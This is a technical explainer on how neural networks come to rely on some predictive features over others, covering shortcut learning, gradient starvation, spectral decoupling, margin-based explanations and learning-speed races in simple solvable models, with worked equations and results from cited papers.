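# Feature competition, gradient starvation and symmetry breaking in neural network training

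## What it means for a network to adopt one feature over another

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training tunes until the function's outputs match a set of known answers. Feature competition arises when several properties of the training data predict those answers. The network could learn any one of these properties or a blend, but it often relies on one and barely learns the rest. Researchers have studied this pattern as shortcut learning, simplicity bias and gradient starvation. When neither the data nor the learning rule favors one property, but a single training run still ends up relying on some more than others, researchers usually call it symmetry breaking.

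*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives a small example in which a network learns to classify images of a white star or a white moon. The stars are larger than the moons, so star images have more white pixels. The network can sort the images by brightness or by shape, and both rules label every training image correctly. The rules also agree on any new image made the same way, so measuring accuracy on such images can't show which one the network uses. Testing it on a small star and a large moon would, because the two rules would label them differently.

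The third regularity in the example was position. Stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network had learned to classify the shapes by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they appeared elsewhere. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar failure with photographs. A network trained on brightened dog pictures and darkened cat pictures scored 100% on test images altered in the same way, but 43.2% on unaltered ones.

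### Training in brief

Training uses a loss to measure how wrong the network is. Squared error is the square of the gap between output and target. Cross-entropy is more common for classification. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1 and a network output f, it equals log(1 + exp(−y·f)). An undecided output of 0 gives a loss of 0.69, and a confident correct output of 5 gives 0.007. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training keeps changing the weights, though by less and less as correct outputs become more confident, whereas squared error stops changing them when the output hits the target.

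At each step, gradient descent computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall for a tiny change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move. As the steps shrink towards zero and their number grows, the path becomes a smooth curve called gradient flow, described by a differential equation in which each weight's rate of change equals minus the gradient. Theorists prefer gradient flow because they can often solve it exactly, but real training takes finite steps, so using one to study the other needs some justification. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019) gave one for a simple two-layer model by proving similar bounds for both versions as long as the learning rate stays below a stated limit.

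The weights also need starting values, called the initialization. Software usually draws small random values, and their typical magnitude is the starting size. Most training processes the data in small batches, in random order. One number, the seed, fixes all of these random choices, so two runs with the same data, architecture and settings but different seeds have different initial weights and a different order of examples.

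An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same source as the training data, so brightness and shape still go together. An out-of-distribution test changes the source systematically, for instance by randomizing object size. Only an out-of-distribution test can show which rule the network follows.

### Features and what gives one an edge

A feature, here, is a property of the input that a network can compute and use to predict the target, such as brightness, outline or position. Many writers divide features into intended ones and shortcuts, but the line depends on what the designer wanted, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. Explaining how features compete does not require one, because gradient descent has no access to the designer's intentions.

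*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that affect whether a network adopts a feature, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how well the feature alone predicts the training target. In the paper's synthetic data, each feature is a number whose sign indicates a class, and its predictivity is the probability that this class is correct, which is 0.5 for a useless feature and 1 for a perfect one. Availability is how easily a given architecture and optimizer extract the feature, apart from its predictivity. The researchers raised availability by multiplying a feature by a constant to make it larger in the input, and lowered it by passing the feature through layers of a random network. In images, availability depended on the number of pixels an object covered.

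How available a feature is depends on both the feature and the network. The star-and-moon network could use position because every pixel had its own weights. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, would have prevented it from using that shortcut.

A feature's strength, which is set by the data, determines how fast the network's reliance on it grows early in training. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an easily computed version, the sum over training examples of the feature's value times the target. Suppose a feature takes the values +c and −c, and its sign matches a ±1 label with probability p. The average product is c(2p − 1). With c = 1, a feature that is right 90% of the time has strength 0.8 per example. A feature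 with c = 2 that is right 80% of the time has strength 1.2 per example, so reliance on it grows faster at first.

Strength therefore mixes the two properties. Hermann and colleagues criticize an earlier definition of strength for the same reason. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines features as directions in a matrix that records how each training output responds to each weight at initialization, and their strengths as the matrix's singular values. The criticism is fair if the aim is to explain why a network prefers a worse predictor, but the combined measure is the one that matters for predicting the speed of learning.

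### Measuring reliance

To find out which features a network relies on, an experimenter has to separate features that occur together in the training data. The experimenter can remove one feature, randomize it so that it carries no information, or reverse it so that it indicates the wrong answer.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on strings of 32 binary digits, with one feature in the first half and another in the second. They then tested each network on strings in which one half had been randomized so that it no longer predicted the label. If accuracy held up, the network had been relying on the other half. They also fitted simple decoders to recover each feature from the network's internal activity. The decoders recovered the easier feature fairly accurately even when it did not predict the label. A feature can therefore be present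 inside a network without affecting its output, so "adopting" a feature has to mean that the output depends on it.

Reversing the usual pairing of feature and class gives larger effects. Hermann and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures of birds whose backgrounds usually matched the bird's class, then compared accuracy on matching and clashing pictures. A larger gap indicated heavier reliance on the background. Some reliance is justified when the background is informative, so in their synthetic experiments they calculated how much an optimal classifier would rely on the feature and subtracted that amount.

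With natural images, the choice of method can change the conclusion about which feature a network has adopted. The best-known reversal test pastes the surface texture of one object onto the shape of another, and standard image networks mostly give the texture's label. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the usual score is a ratio, so a network that gets the shape right 8% of the time and the texture 2% scores the same as one with 80% and 20%. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed features instead in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. A standard ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed texture away, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting the image into a fine grid and shuffling the pieces.

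Shuffling may do more damage than smoothing, though. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimated how much harder each alteration makes it to tell categories apart, then compared alterations of similar severity. All five convolutional networks they tested now lost more from the removal of texture. Matching severity may not fully explain this reversal, because they also replaced shuffling with a smooth warping of the image. In their representative unmatched settings, ResNet50 already kept less accuracy under blur (64%) than under warping (72%). It seems safest to read any claim that a network "uses texture" as a claim about its response to a particular intervention at a particular severity.

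### A two-feature toy model

A model with two features and one target avoids these troubles, and the mechanisms in later sections are easiest to see in it. Its output is

f = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the strengths of the two features, both positive and fixed by the data, and w₁ and w₂ are the effective weights that training adjusts. The target is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − f)². The difference 1 − f is the shared error: one number, common to both features.

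In a deep network, a signal's overall effect is a product of weights from several layers. The toy model represents this by setting w₁ = u₁^L and w₂ = u₂^L, with u₁ and u₂ positive. The exponent L is the multiplicative depth, the number of trainable weights multiplied together. Zhao and colleagues study the fuller version, with L separate weights per feature and many training examples. If a feature's L weights start equal, they stay equal, so a single variable u can represent them all, with a change in the time scale.

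Gradient flow on this loss gives, for each feature,

du/dt = L · a · u^(L−1) · (1 − f)

with that feature's own a and u. In words: a weight grows in proportion to its feature's strength, to a power of its own present size, and to the error that remains. Strength is constant throughout. The error is the same for both features at any moment, and it shrinks whichever of them is responsible for the progress. The size term depends on depth. With L = 1 it equals 1 and drops out, so a small weight grows as fast as a large one of equal strength. With L = 2, a weight of 0.10 grows twice as fast as a weight of 0.05, and with L = 3 four times as fast.

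Training stops when a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ = 1, and many pairs of weights satisfy that. With both strengths equal to 1, these three all have zero loss:

| Final weights (w₁, w₂) | Output in training | Feature 2 removed | Feature 2 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (½, ½) | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The second column is for the star-and-moon problem discussed earlier, and the last two are for the reliance tests. A network has adopted feature 1 if its values at the end of training are close to those in the top row.

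The model makes several simplifications. Either feature alone can bring the error to zero, so the model cannot represent a feature that is right only 90% of the time, and predictivity matters only through its contribution to strength. Weights cannot change sign, and there is no sampling noise.

### Three separate questions

Discussions of feature competition often conflate three questions: which feature the network learns first, whether learning it suppresses the other, and whether the same feature dominates in every run. The answer to one doesn't necessarily determine the answers to the others.

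In the toy model, the feature that comes first is the one whose product, a₁w₁ or a₂w₂, first reaches some modest level, say a tenth. Zhao and colleagues describe the time a feature needs as a distance divided by a speed, where the initial weights set the distance and the correlation with the target sets the speed. A feature less correlated with the target can therefore come first if its initial weights leave it a short enough distance.

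Suppression is the amount by which feature 2 ends training short of the level it would reach without feature 1. With a₁ set to zero, that level is a₂w₂ = 1. A feature can be learned later without being suppressed. In the model that Gissin and colleagues analysed, each weight has its own target and therefore its own error. Deep versions with small initial weights learn the large targets well before the small ones, but eventually learn them all. Suppression also does not have to involve chance. *Gradient Starvation* defines one feature as starving another if increasing the first feature's strength lowers the network's response to the second at the trained optimum. This definition does not depend on timing, and the paper applies it to a linearized, penalized model whose loss has a single minimum, so training ends there from any initial weights.

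A single training run cannot show whether the winning feature changes between seeds. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that networks differing only in seed, with equivalent in-distribution scores, could behave very differently on tests of specific abilities and could encode different shortcuts. Misleading training data alone would not explain these differences, because it should make identically trained networks fail in the same way when used.

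A consistent preference for one feature is weak evidence unless the seeds varied. Hermann and Lampinen found that when two visual features predicted the label equally well, networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. The order was the same in two architectures, which suggests a cause in the data or in something convolutional networks share. But Hermann and Lampinen kept the weight initializations fixed across experiments, so their result is little evidence of whether the order would hold with other seeds.

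Averages over seeds can also mislead. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports on language models trained from 50 seeds on sentences that favoured either a rule based on grammatical structure or one based on word order. When one type of sentence dominated, the models usually settled on the matching rule. With certain mixtures, the runs that stabilized split into two clusters, scoring near 100% or near 0% on the out-of-distribution test, so their mean score would not have described any of them.

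## Gradient starvation: how a learned feature removes the training signal for others

Gradient starvation is the loss of training signal for one feature because another has already reduced the shared error. It is an explanation of suppression, in which a network that has learned one good predictor may never properly learn a second, even though the second is in the training data throughout. Similarly, animals often fail to learn that a light predicts food when a tone already does. The basic mechanism follows from the gradient formula.

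### How the signal fades

For an example with label y and output f, the margin is m = y·f. It is positive when the network has the class right, and it grows with confidence. The cross-entropy loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), falls as the margin grows, with a slope of size

q = 1 / (1 + exp(m))

This q is the probability that the network gives to the wrong class, so it measures the example's remaining error. When the network gives both classes equal probability, q is 0.5. At a margin of 5, q is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller.

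In a linear model with two features, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, gradient flow changes the second weight at the rate

dw₂/dt = sum over examples of q · y · x₂

The product y·x₂ is fixed by the data, so only q changes, and it depends on the total output regardless of which feature produced it. Suppose w₁ grows quickly and brings every example to a margin of 5 while w₂ is still near zero. Feature 2 predicts the labels as well as before, but w₂ now grows 75 times more slowly than at the start, and it slows further as the margins rise. Only examples that feature 1 gets wrong could still give w₂ a large gradient, and there are none if feature 1 is right everywhere.

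### A common feature and a rare one

Tachet des Combes and colleagues, who coined the term "gradient starvation", calculated how severe the effect can be when one feature is more common than another. In their setting, every example of one class contains feature 1, a fraction λ of those examples also contains feature 2, and the other class contains neither. Any example that contains feature 2 therefore also contains feature 1 and belongs to the first class.

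The network has one hidden layer. Let α and β be the hidden layer's responses to features 1 and 2, and z the weight that carries them to the output. The margin is z(α + β) on an example with both features and zα on an example with feature 1 alone. Gradient flow gives

dα/dt = λ · z · q(both) + (1 − λ) · z · q(feature 1 alone)

dβ/dt = λ · z · q(both)

Examples with both features have the larger margin, so q(both) is the smaller of the two errors. Putting it in place of q(feature 1 alone) can only lower the first line, which leaves

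dα/dt ≥ z · q(both) = (1/λ) · dβ/dt

So α grows at least 1/λ times as fast as β, and if it also starts at least 1/λ times as large, β never exceeds λα. Suppose training stops once the network is 99.99% confident on examples with feature 1 alone, when zα = log(9999) = 9.21. With λ = 0.1, zβ is at most 0.92, and the network's confidence on an input containing only feature 2 is at most 1/(1 + exp(−0.92)), or 72%. Stopping at 99% lowers this limit to 61%. With λ = 0.5 and stopping at 99.99%, the limit is 99%, so the bound is restrictive only for rare features.

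Nearly all of feature 2's shortfall comes from sharing examples with feature 1, rather than from being rarer. Suppose the two features never occur in the same example, but feature 2 is still a tenth as common, both responses start at zero and z stays at 1. In the time feature 1 takes to reach 99.99%, feature 2 reaches 99.9%. The network learns feature 2 more slowly because it is rarer, but the error on feature 2's examples stays large until the network has learned them.

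The proof relies on strong assumptions. Inputs from the same class must point in broadly similar directions, inputs from different classes must not, and each hidden unit must start out active for only one class. In the paper's experiment, which didn't impose these restrictions, a network trained on brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats failed on unaltered pictures. But the experiment measured accuracy rather than gradients, so it doesn't isolate gradient starvation as the cause. Brightness was also probably easier to extract than whiskers or ears, so most explanations of shortcut learning would predict the same failure.

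*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) measured gradient starvation more directly by tracking gradients in networks that combine images with a second, more informative kind of input. When both inputs fed one shared loss, the gradient reaching the image branch spiked and then faded early. A separate auxiliary objective sustained it. Gradients shrink in any network that is fitting its data, so the evidence for starvation comes mainly from the comparison with the auxiliary objective.

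### The theory for linearized networks

*Gradient Starvation* extends the 2018 argument from differences in frequency to differences in strength of any origin. It opens with an example in which two classes of points form interlocking crescents in the plane, and a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary between them. If the crescents are shifted slightly, so that a straight line can just separate them, the network learns a nearly straight boundary that ignores the vertical axis and passes very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalization and a different optimizer all failed to restore the curved boundary.

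The theory replaces the network with a linear approximation, which is accurate for very wide networks because their weights barely move during training. The approximation depends on the matrix of output responses to the weights at initialization, here called Φ, with one row per training example and one column per weight. Multiplying every row by its example's label and taking the singular value decomposition gives

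YΦ = U S Vᵀ

The rows of Vᵀ are the features, and the diagonal entries of S are their strengths, s₁, s₂ and so on. Each column of U measures how much of one feature each example contains, with a positive entry where the feature points to the correct label. The network's response to a feature is the sum of the examples' margins, weighted by the entries in that feature's column of U.

Training minimizes cross-entropy plus a small penalty, κ/2 times the sum of squared weights. At the minimum, each example's margin is a linear combination of the remaining errors q of all the examples, with coefficients given by the matrix U S² Uᵀ/κ. Because of the matrix's off-diagonal entries, fitting one example changes the error left on another. These entries are zero when all features are equally strong or when each feature occurs in a single example.

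The main theorem covers a small departure from the second case. Two features each belong mostly to their own example or block of examples, but overlap slightly. If feature 1 is stronger, strengthening it further lowers the trained network's response to feature 2, which is how the paper defines starvation. The proof assumes a weak penalty and keeps only first-order terms in the overlap. In a numerical check with two examples and a larger overlap, the response to feature 2 also fell as s₁ increased from 2 to 6 with s₂ fixed at 2.

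These features are mathematical directions and may not match properties a person would name. The columns of U are orthogonal, so at most one of them can be positive in every example. Two properties that both predict every label, like brightness and shape in the star-and-moon data, therefore can't be two separate features in this sense. In the toy model from the previous section, with L = 1, the decomposition finds one feature, a weighted sum of the two inputs.

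This matters for the claim that starvation is specific to cross-entropy. *Gradient Starvation* conjectures that networks trained with squared error owe their robustness to a lack of starvation, since each singular direction in a linearized network then approaches its target independently of the rest. Two properties that make up one direction still share an error, though. Starting from zero weights, the toy model with L = 1 ends with

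a₂w₂ = a₂² / (a₁² + a₂²)

When both features have strength 1, feature 2 supplies half of the output. Raising feature 1's strength, a₁, to 2 cuts feature 2's share to a fifth, although feature 2 would supply the whole output if it were the only feature. If "feature" means a property such as brightness, this reduction is starvation under squared error.

Since the penalized loss has only one minimum, the seed can affect the outcome only through Φ, which depends on the initial weights. Lim, Kim and Moon explain in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) that this influence disappears as networks get wider, because the matrix ΦΦᵀ that governs learning becomes the same for every initialization. The theory can therefore account for a feature that loses in every run, and some experiments show such regularity. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports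 that coarse image patterns starve fine ones, with similar trends across seeds on four datasets. It also notes that the earlier paper never explicitly shows gradients shrinking during training.

### Spectral decoupling

*Gradient Starvation* derives a remedy, spectral decoupling, from its equations. This method replaces the penalty on the weights with one on the outputs, adding κ/2 · f² to the loss of each example. The feature strengths then cancel out of the equation for the remaining errors, and each example's error settles at a level that doesn't depend on the other examples.

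Since f² = m², the penalty makes the loss of each example log(1 + exp(−m)) + κm²/2, which is lowest at a single margin. For κ = 0.01 that margin is about 3.4, a confidence of 97%. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence rises, so a network can keep reducing the loss by amplifying a feature it already uses. With the penalty, amplification eventually raises the loss on examples where that feature is already strong, and the network has to use something else to improve the examples where that feature is weak.

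This reading also implies that the remedy should fail when the first feature alone gives every example the same margin, because the penalty then only lowers the level at which learning stops. This happens in the toy model, where the output settles below 1 and the two features contribute in the same proportions as before.

The best-known test used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added colour. The network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of training images, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network using shape could score 75% at best. Over ten runs, networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy averaged 23.7% on the test images, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so they consistently relied on colour. Networks trained with spectral decoupling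 averaged 68.4%, not far below the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images.

The decoupled network still used colour. With the digits removed and only the colour left, both networks scored 9.4%, so both followed colour over 90% of the time. But the decoupled network was much less confident, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present.

This result is weaker evidence about starvation than it looks. Colour was the better predictor in training. A rule based only on colour would have been right at least 80% of the time, whereas the decoupled network's training accuracy was 70.0%. The researchers had tuned the method on the test environment, with its reversed colours, as is customary for this benchmark. They acknowledge that this isn't possible in general, and that the result shows only that the penalty gives some control over which features a network learns. Tuning on data like the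 training set would probably have favoured colour. They also noticed that the best time to switch on the penalty, step 450, was when ordinary overfitting began, which might offer a way to tune without the test environment.

A second test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the target. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images, so a network could do well by using gender to predict hair colour. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 40.35% with ordinary cross-entropy to 83.24% with spectral decoupling, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. A method that used explicit group labels in training reached 87.78% on the worst group. This version of spectral decoupling pulled the outputs towards a chosen value for each class instead of towards zero. The researchers picked its four settings for the best worst-group accuracy,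 which required knowing the groups.

### When the features are in different examples

Starvation in this form requires features to occur in the same examples. If feature 1 occurs in some examples and feature 2 in others, learning feature 1 does not change the error on the examples with feature 2. The two features can still compete for the network's limited number of neurons, but the gradient for feature 1 fades as it is learned, which helps feature 2 if it is learned later.

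*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a mixture of regression tasks that share one hidden layer. Each task needs several internal features, some more important than others. The paper proves that the best layer of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency times the feature's importance within that task. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and feature importance in both falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.059. All four exceed the 0.05 utility of the rare task's most important feature, so the best layer includes a feature for the rare task only if its width is at least five.

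Whether a network retains what it learns about a rare task depends on how much of the common tasks remains unlearned. Huang and colleagues showed that the gradient from the common tasks is at most a constant times the square root of the remaining error on them. As a wide network eliminates this error, the gradient weakens, and the spare neurons can accumulate what they learn from the rare task. A narrow network always has some error left on the common tasks. It learns a little from each batch of rare examples, but updates for the common tasks overwrite this before the next such batch arrives.

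To test this in language models, Huang and colleagues trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters and inserted artificial tasks into the text at controlled rates. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. Loss was higher when the same number of examples came in larger, less frequent groups. In a 20-million-parameter model, gradients from ordinary text had an average cosine similarity of 0.10 with the direction for learning one of the tasks, though this varied widely from batch to batch. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the average was almost exactly zero. Huang and colleagues present this as one reason larger models do better, alongside greater expressive power and more efficient use of data.

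A network may therefore fail on a rare pattern because features compete for neurons, or because another feature has removed the shared error needed to learn the pattern. Extra width can fix the first problem but not the second. The theorem in *Gradient Starvation* is already about networks of unlimited width.

### The margin explanation

A rival explanation attributes reliance on shortcuts to the solution that training approaches rather than to how training proceeds. If a linear model can classify all its training examples correctly, gradient descent on cross-entropy keeps enlarging the weights, and their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every example a margin of at least 1. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*,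 argue that this bias toward the max-margin classifier is enough to produce reliance on shortcuts.

In one example, each input contains a stable feature that always equals the label, ±1, and a shortcut feature equal to ±B whose sign matches the label 90% of the time. The other coordinates are random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 such inputs, with B = 10 and 300 coordinates, classified every training example correctly but had under 40% accuracy on data where the shortcut's correlation with the label was reversed.

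The reason is that the max-margin classifier minimizes the sum of squared weights. Using the stable feature alone takes a weight of 1, which adds 1 to the sum. Using the shortcut takes a weight of only 1/10, which adds 0.01, but it gets the exceptions wrong. The model can correct each exception by memorizing its noise, which means moving the margin from −1 to +1. With d noise coordinates, each correction adds at least about 2²/d. With ten exceptions and 3,000 noise coordinates, the shortcut and the corrections together add a few hundredths. Puli and colleagues proved that when exceptions are few and both B and the number of coordinates are large enough, the max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the stable feature. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than examples.

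They also proved that in such a model, the only solution with all margins equal uses only the stable feature. They therefore proposed a family of losses that favour equal margins. Spectral decoupling belongs to this family because its loss for each example is lowest at one fixed margin. It brought their linear model to 100% test accuracy.

Puli and colleagues take this success as evidence against the starvation theory. The theory's main theorem assumes that different training examples barely overlap, but in their data, two inputs with the same label and the same shortcut overlap heavily. The objection is valid for the theorem. The derivation of spectral decoupling doesn't need small overlaps, but the cancellation it relies on requires at least as many weights as examples, and their model had 300 weights for 1,000 examples. The equal-margin argument covers this case without any such condition.

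Their example still begins as the starvation account describes. The factor of ten makes the shortcut's weight grow first, and the error on most examples then fades. Only the exceptions still have a large error, which either the stable feature or memorized noise can remove. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens next in a similar model. Without noise to memorize, the network learns the shortcut first, but errors on the exceptions then push it to rely on the stable feature alone. With enough noise coordinates, it memorizes the exceptions and keeps following the shortcut on new inputs. So a shortcut that predicts imperfectly starves the stable feature only temporarily, unless memorization removes the remaining error.

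Lim and colleagues object to the margin explanation from another side. They studied linear networks trained with squared error, which has no preference for large margins, on data in clusters, with most examples in clusters that share a shortcut. When the cluster centres are orthogonal and of length 1, the best-fitting network gives the direction of a cluster the weight

π / (v + π)

where π is the share of the data in that cluster and v is the average variance within clusters. With v = 0.1, a cluster holding 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.82 and one holding 5% gets 0.33. As v shrinks to zero, both weights approach 1 and the imbalance disappears. Lim and colleagues also report that a preference for the larger clusters can survive spectral decoupling and the other margin-controlling losses.

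The disagreement is mostly due to differences in how much the stable feature varies. In Puli and colleagues' example, it has the same value in every member of a class, so a network can equalize all the margins by using it alone. If the feature varies between examples, as hair colour does between photographs, using it alone can't produce equal margins, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### How the remedies performed later

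Puli and colleagues compared spectral decoupling with their own losses on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments. Waterbirds shows birds against misleading backgrounds, while CivilComments involves detecting toxic comments, with mentions of demographic groups acting as the shortcut. They tuned the settings either with group labels on the validation data or with class labels only. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over two seeds. The first figure is for tuning with group labels and the second is for tuning without them.

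| Training loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| Logarithmic output penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Loss that rises past a set margin | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

All three modified losses beat ordinary cross-entropy in every comparison, including those without group labels, which partly addresses the concern about tuning. On CelebA, though, spectral decoupling scored 11 points lower without group labels. We can't tell from the scores which theory is right, because both predict that spectral decoupling should help.

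Bayat and colleagues aimed their remedy at memorization instead. They trained two networks on random halves of the data, used each to predict the half it had not seen, and shifted the main network's outputs during training so that examples with wrong held-out predictions counted for more. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA reached 90.5% when they used group labels to select the model and 89.9% when they did not. Both results are well above those for spectral decoupling, but the baselines in these papers differ too much for a direct comparison. Ordinary cross-entropy scores 40.35% on CelebA's worst group in *Gradient Starvation*, 47.2% in Bayat and colleagues' paper and 72.8% in Puli and colleagues' paper.

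Much of that spread probably comes from optimizer settings. Puli and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate and weight decay changed the worst-group accuracy of ordinary cross-entropy training on CelebA by more than 20 points. In their best run, which used a large learning rate and strong weight decay, the margins never grew very large, and the majority and the exceptions ended with similar losses. With the same data and loss, a feature can therefore be heavily or only mildly suppressed, depending on settings that many experimenters treat as routine.

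## Learning as a race between features that start small

Gradient starvation explains how a feature that has fallen behind loses its training signal, but not which feature gets ahead. When a network's weights start small, that depends largely on how fast the network learns each feature. The network barely relies on a feature for much of the time it takes to learn it, so it can finish learning a faster feature before a slower one has any visible effect.

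### How long one feature takes

With a single feature, the toy model's equation is

du/dt = L · a · u^(L−1) · (1 − a·u^L)

For L of 2 or more, growth is slow at first because of the factor u^(L−1). When several weights multiply together and all of them are 0.01, changing one hardly changes the output, so its gradient is tiny even though the error is at its largest. As each weight grows, it increases the gradients of the others, and growth accelerates. Growth stops when the error, 1 − a·u^L, reaches zero. With L = 1, growth is fastest at the start.

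For L = 2, the effective weight w = u² follows

dw/dt = 4a · w · (1 − a·w)

While a·w is small, w grows exponentially from its starting value w₀, as w₀·exp(4at). The time to learn the feature is therefore about

t ≈ ln(1/w₀) / (4a)

Suppose a = 1 and u starts at 0.01, so w₀ = 0.0001. The formula gives a time of 9.21/4 = 2.30. In the exact solution, the output reaches 1% of the target at time 1.15, 50% at 2.30 and 90% at 2.85, so half the time needed to reach 50% goes to reaching the first 1%.

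For L of 3 or more, the early equation is du/dt = L·a·u^(L−1). It makes the quantity u^(−(L−2)) fall at the constant rate L(L−2)a. This quantity starts out very large, and the feature is learned when it gets down to around 1, which takes about

t ≈ u₀^(−(L−2)) / (L(L−2)a)

With L = 3, a = 1 and u₀ = 0.01, this is 100/3 ≈ 33.3. The output doesn't reach 1% of the target until time 31.8, but it reaches 90% only 1.5 time units later.

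Both times are inversely proportional to the feature's strength, but the starting size affects them very differently. Cutting u₀ from 0.01 to 0.001 lengthens the wait from 2.30 to 3.45 with L = 2, and from 33 to 333 with L = 3. A feature that happens to start larger therefore gains a bigger advantage when more weights multiply together. Whether that advantage can outweigh a difference in strength depends on how close the strengths are.

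Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that the same logarithm and powers apply to nonlinear networks, except that the exponent depends on the number of layers that start small, not on the total number of layers. If only one layer starts small, shrinking it further does not appreciably lengthen the delay. Width, extra layers of ordinary size and the choice of activation function change the time only by a constant factor. The time is inversely proportional to feature strength, which in this setting is the length of a vector. In simulations with one to six small layers, they fitted one constant per case at the smallest starting size, and the formula then closely predicted the times at the other sizes. The proof applies to networks with smooth activation functions, such as tanh, trained on squared error, and it covers only the first departure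 from near-zero output.

### Several features with separate errors

The standard solvable case with many features is a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn. It can only compute linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because the matrices multiply each other. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved this training process exactly for networks with one hidden layer.

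They started from the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. Its singular value decomposition splits it into modes, each of which links one pattern across the inputs to one pattern across the outputs, with a singular value s as its strength. If b is the strength of the same mode in the network's current input-output map, then in suitable time units

db/dt = 2b(s − b)

b(t) = s·exp(2st) / (exp(2st) − 1 + s/b₀)

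This is the S-shaped curve of the toy model with L = 2. A mode reaches half of s at time ln(s/b₀ − 1)/(2s), so the network learns stronger modes first.

Saxe's *Models of representation learning dynamics* gives an example with four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All of them grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying or petals. In a table of items and properties, with a 1 for each property an item has and a 0 otherwise, the strongest mode captures what all four items share and has s = 2.65. The distinction between animals and plants has s = 1.73, and the distinctions between canary and salmon and between oak and rose both have s = 1. The network learns all of these modes, the broad distinctions before the fine ones. Starting from b₀ = 0.001, it is halfway to learning the shared properties at time 1.49, the distinction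 between animals and plants at 2.15, and both fine distinctions at 3.45.

The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights aligned with the modes. Without that alignment, different modes push each other towards different combinations of hidden units, while each mode's weights in the two layers reinforce each other. In simulations that start from small random weights, the modes soon separate, and the solution remains a good approximation.

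### Order and exclusion

Each mode in the linear network has its own error, s − b, so the race determines only the order in which the network learns them. In the toy model, the features share one error, so the race also determines how much of each feature the network ever learns.

Suppose feature 1 has strength 1, feature 2 has strength ½, and both effective weights start at 0.0001 with L = 2. If each feature had its own error, the output would get halfway to the target at time 2.30 for feature 1 and 4.95 for feature 2, and both would finish. With a shared error, dividing one growth equation by the other shows that at every moment

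w₂/w₀ = (w₁/w₀)^(a₂/a₁)

Here the exponent is ½, so w₂ grows only a hundredfold, to 0.01, while w₁ grows nearly ten-thousandfold, to 0.995. The output is then at the target and training stops, with feature 2 supplying 0.5% of the output. The table shows how this share depends on depth and starting size.

| Multiplicative depth | Starting value of each effective weight | Feature 2's final share of the output |
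|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 0 | 20% |
| L = 2 | 0.1 | 15% |
| L = 2 | 0.0001 | 0.5% |
| L = 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0004% |

A shared error alone leaves feature 2 with a fifth of the output, as found earlier. For feature 2 to be almost entirely excluded, each feature's growth must also depend on its current size, and both features must start small enough for this effect to have time to act. If the two features are equally strong, only their starting weights can separate them. For example, when networks were given two copies of the same input, *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) found that many relied mainly on one copy, with no overall preference for either.

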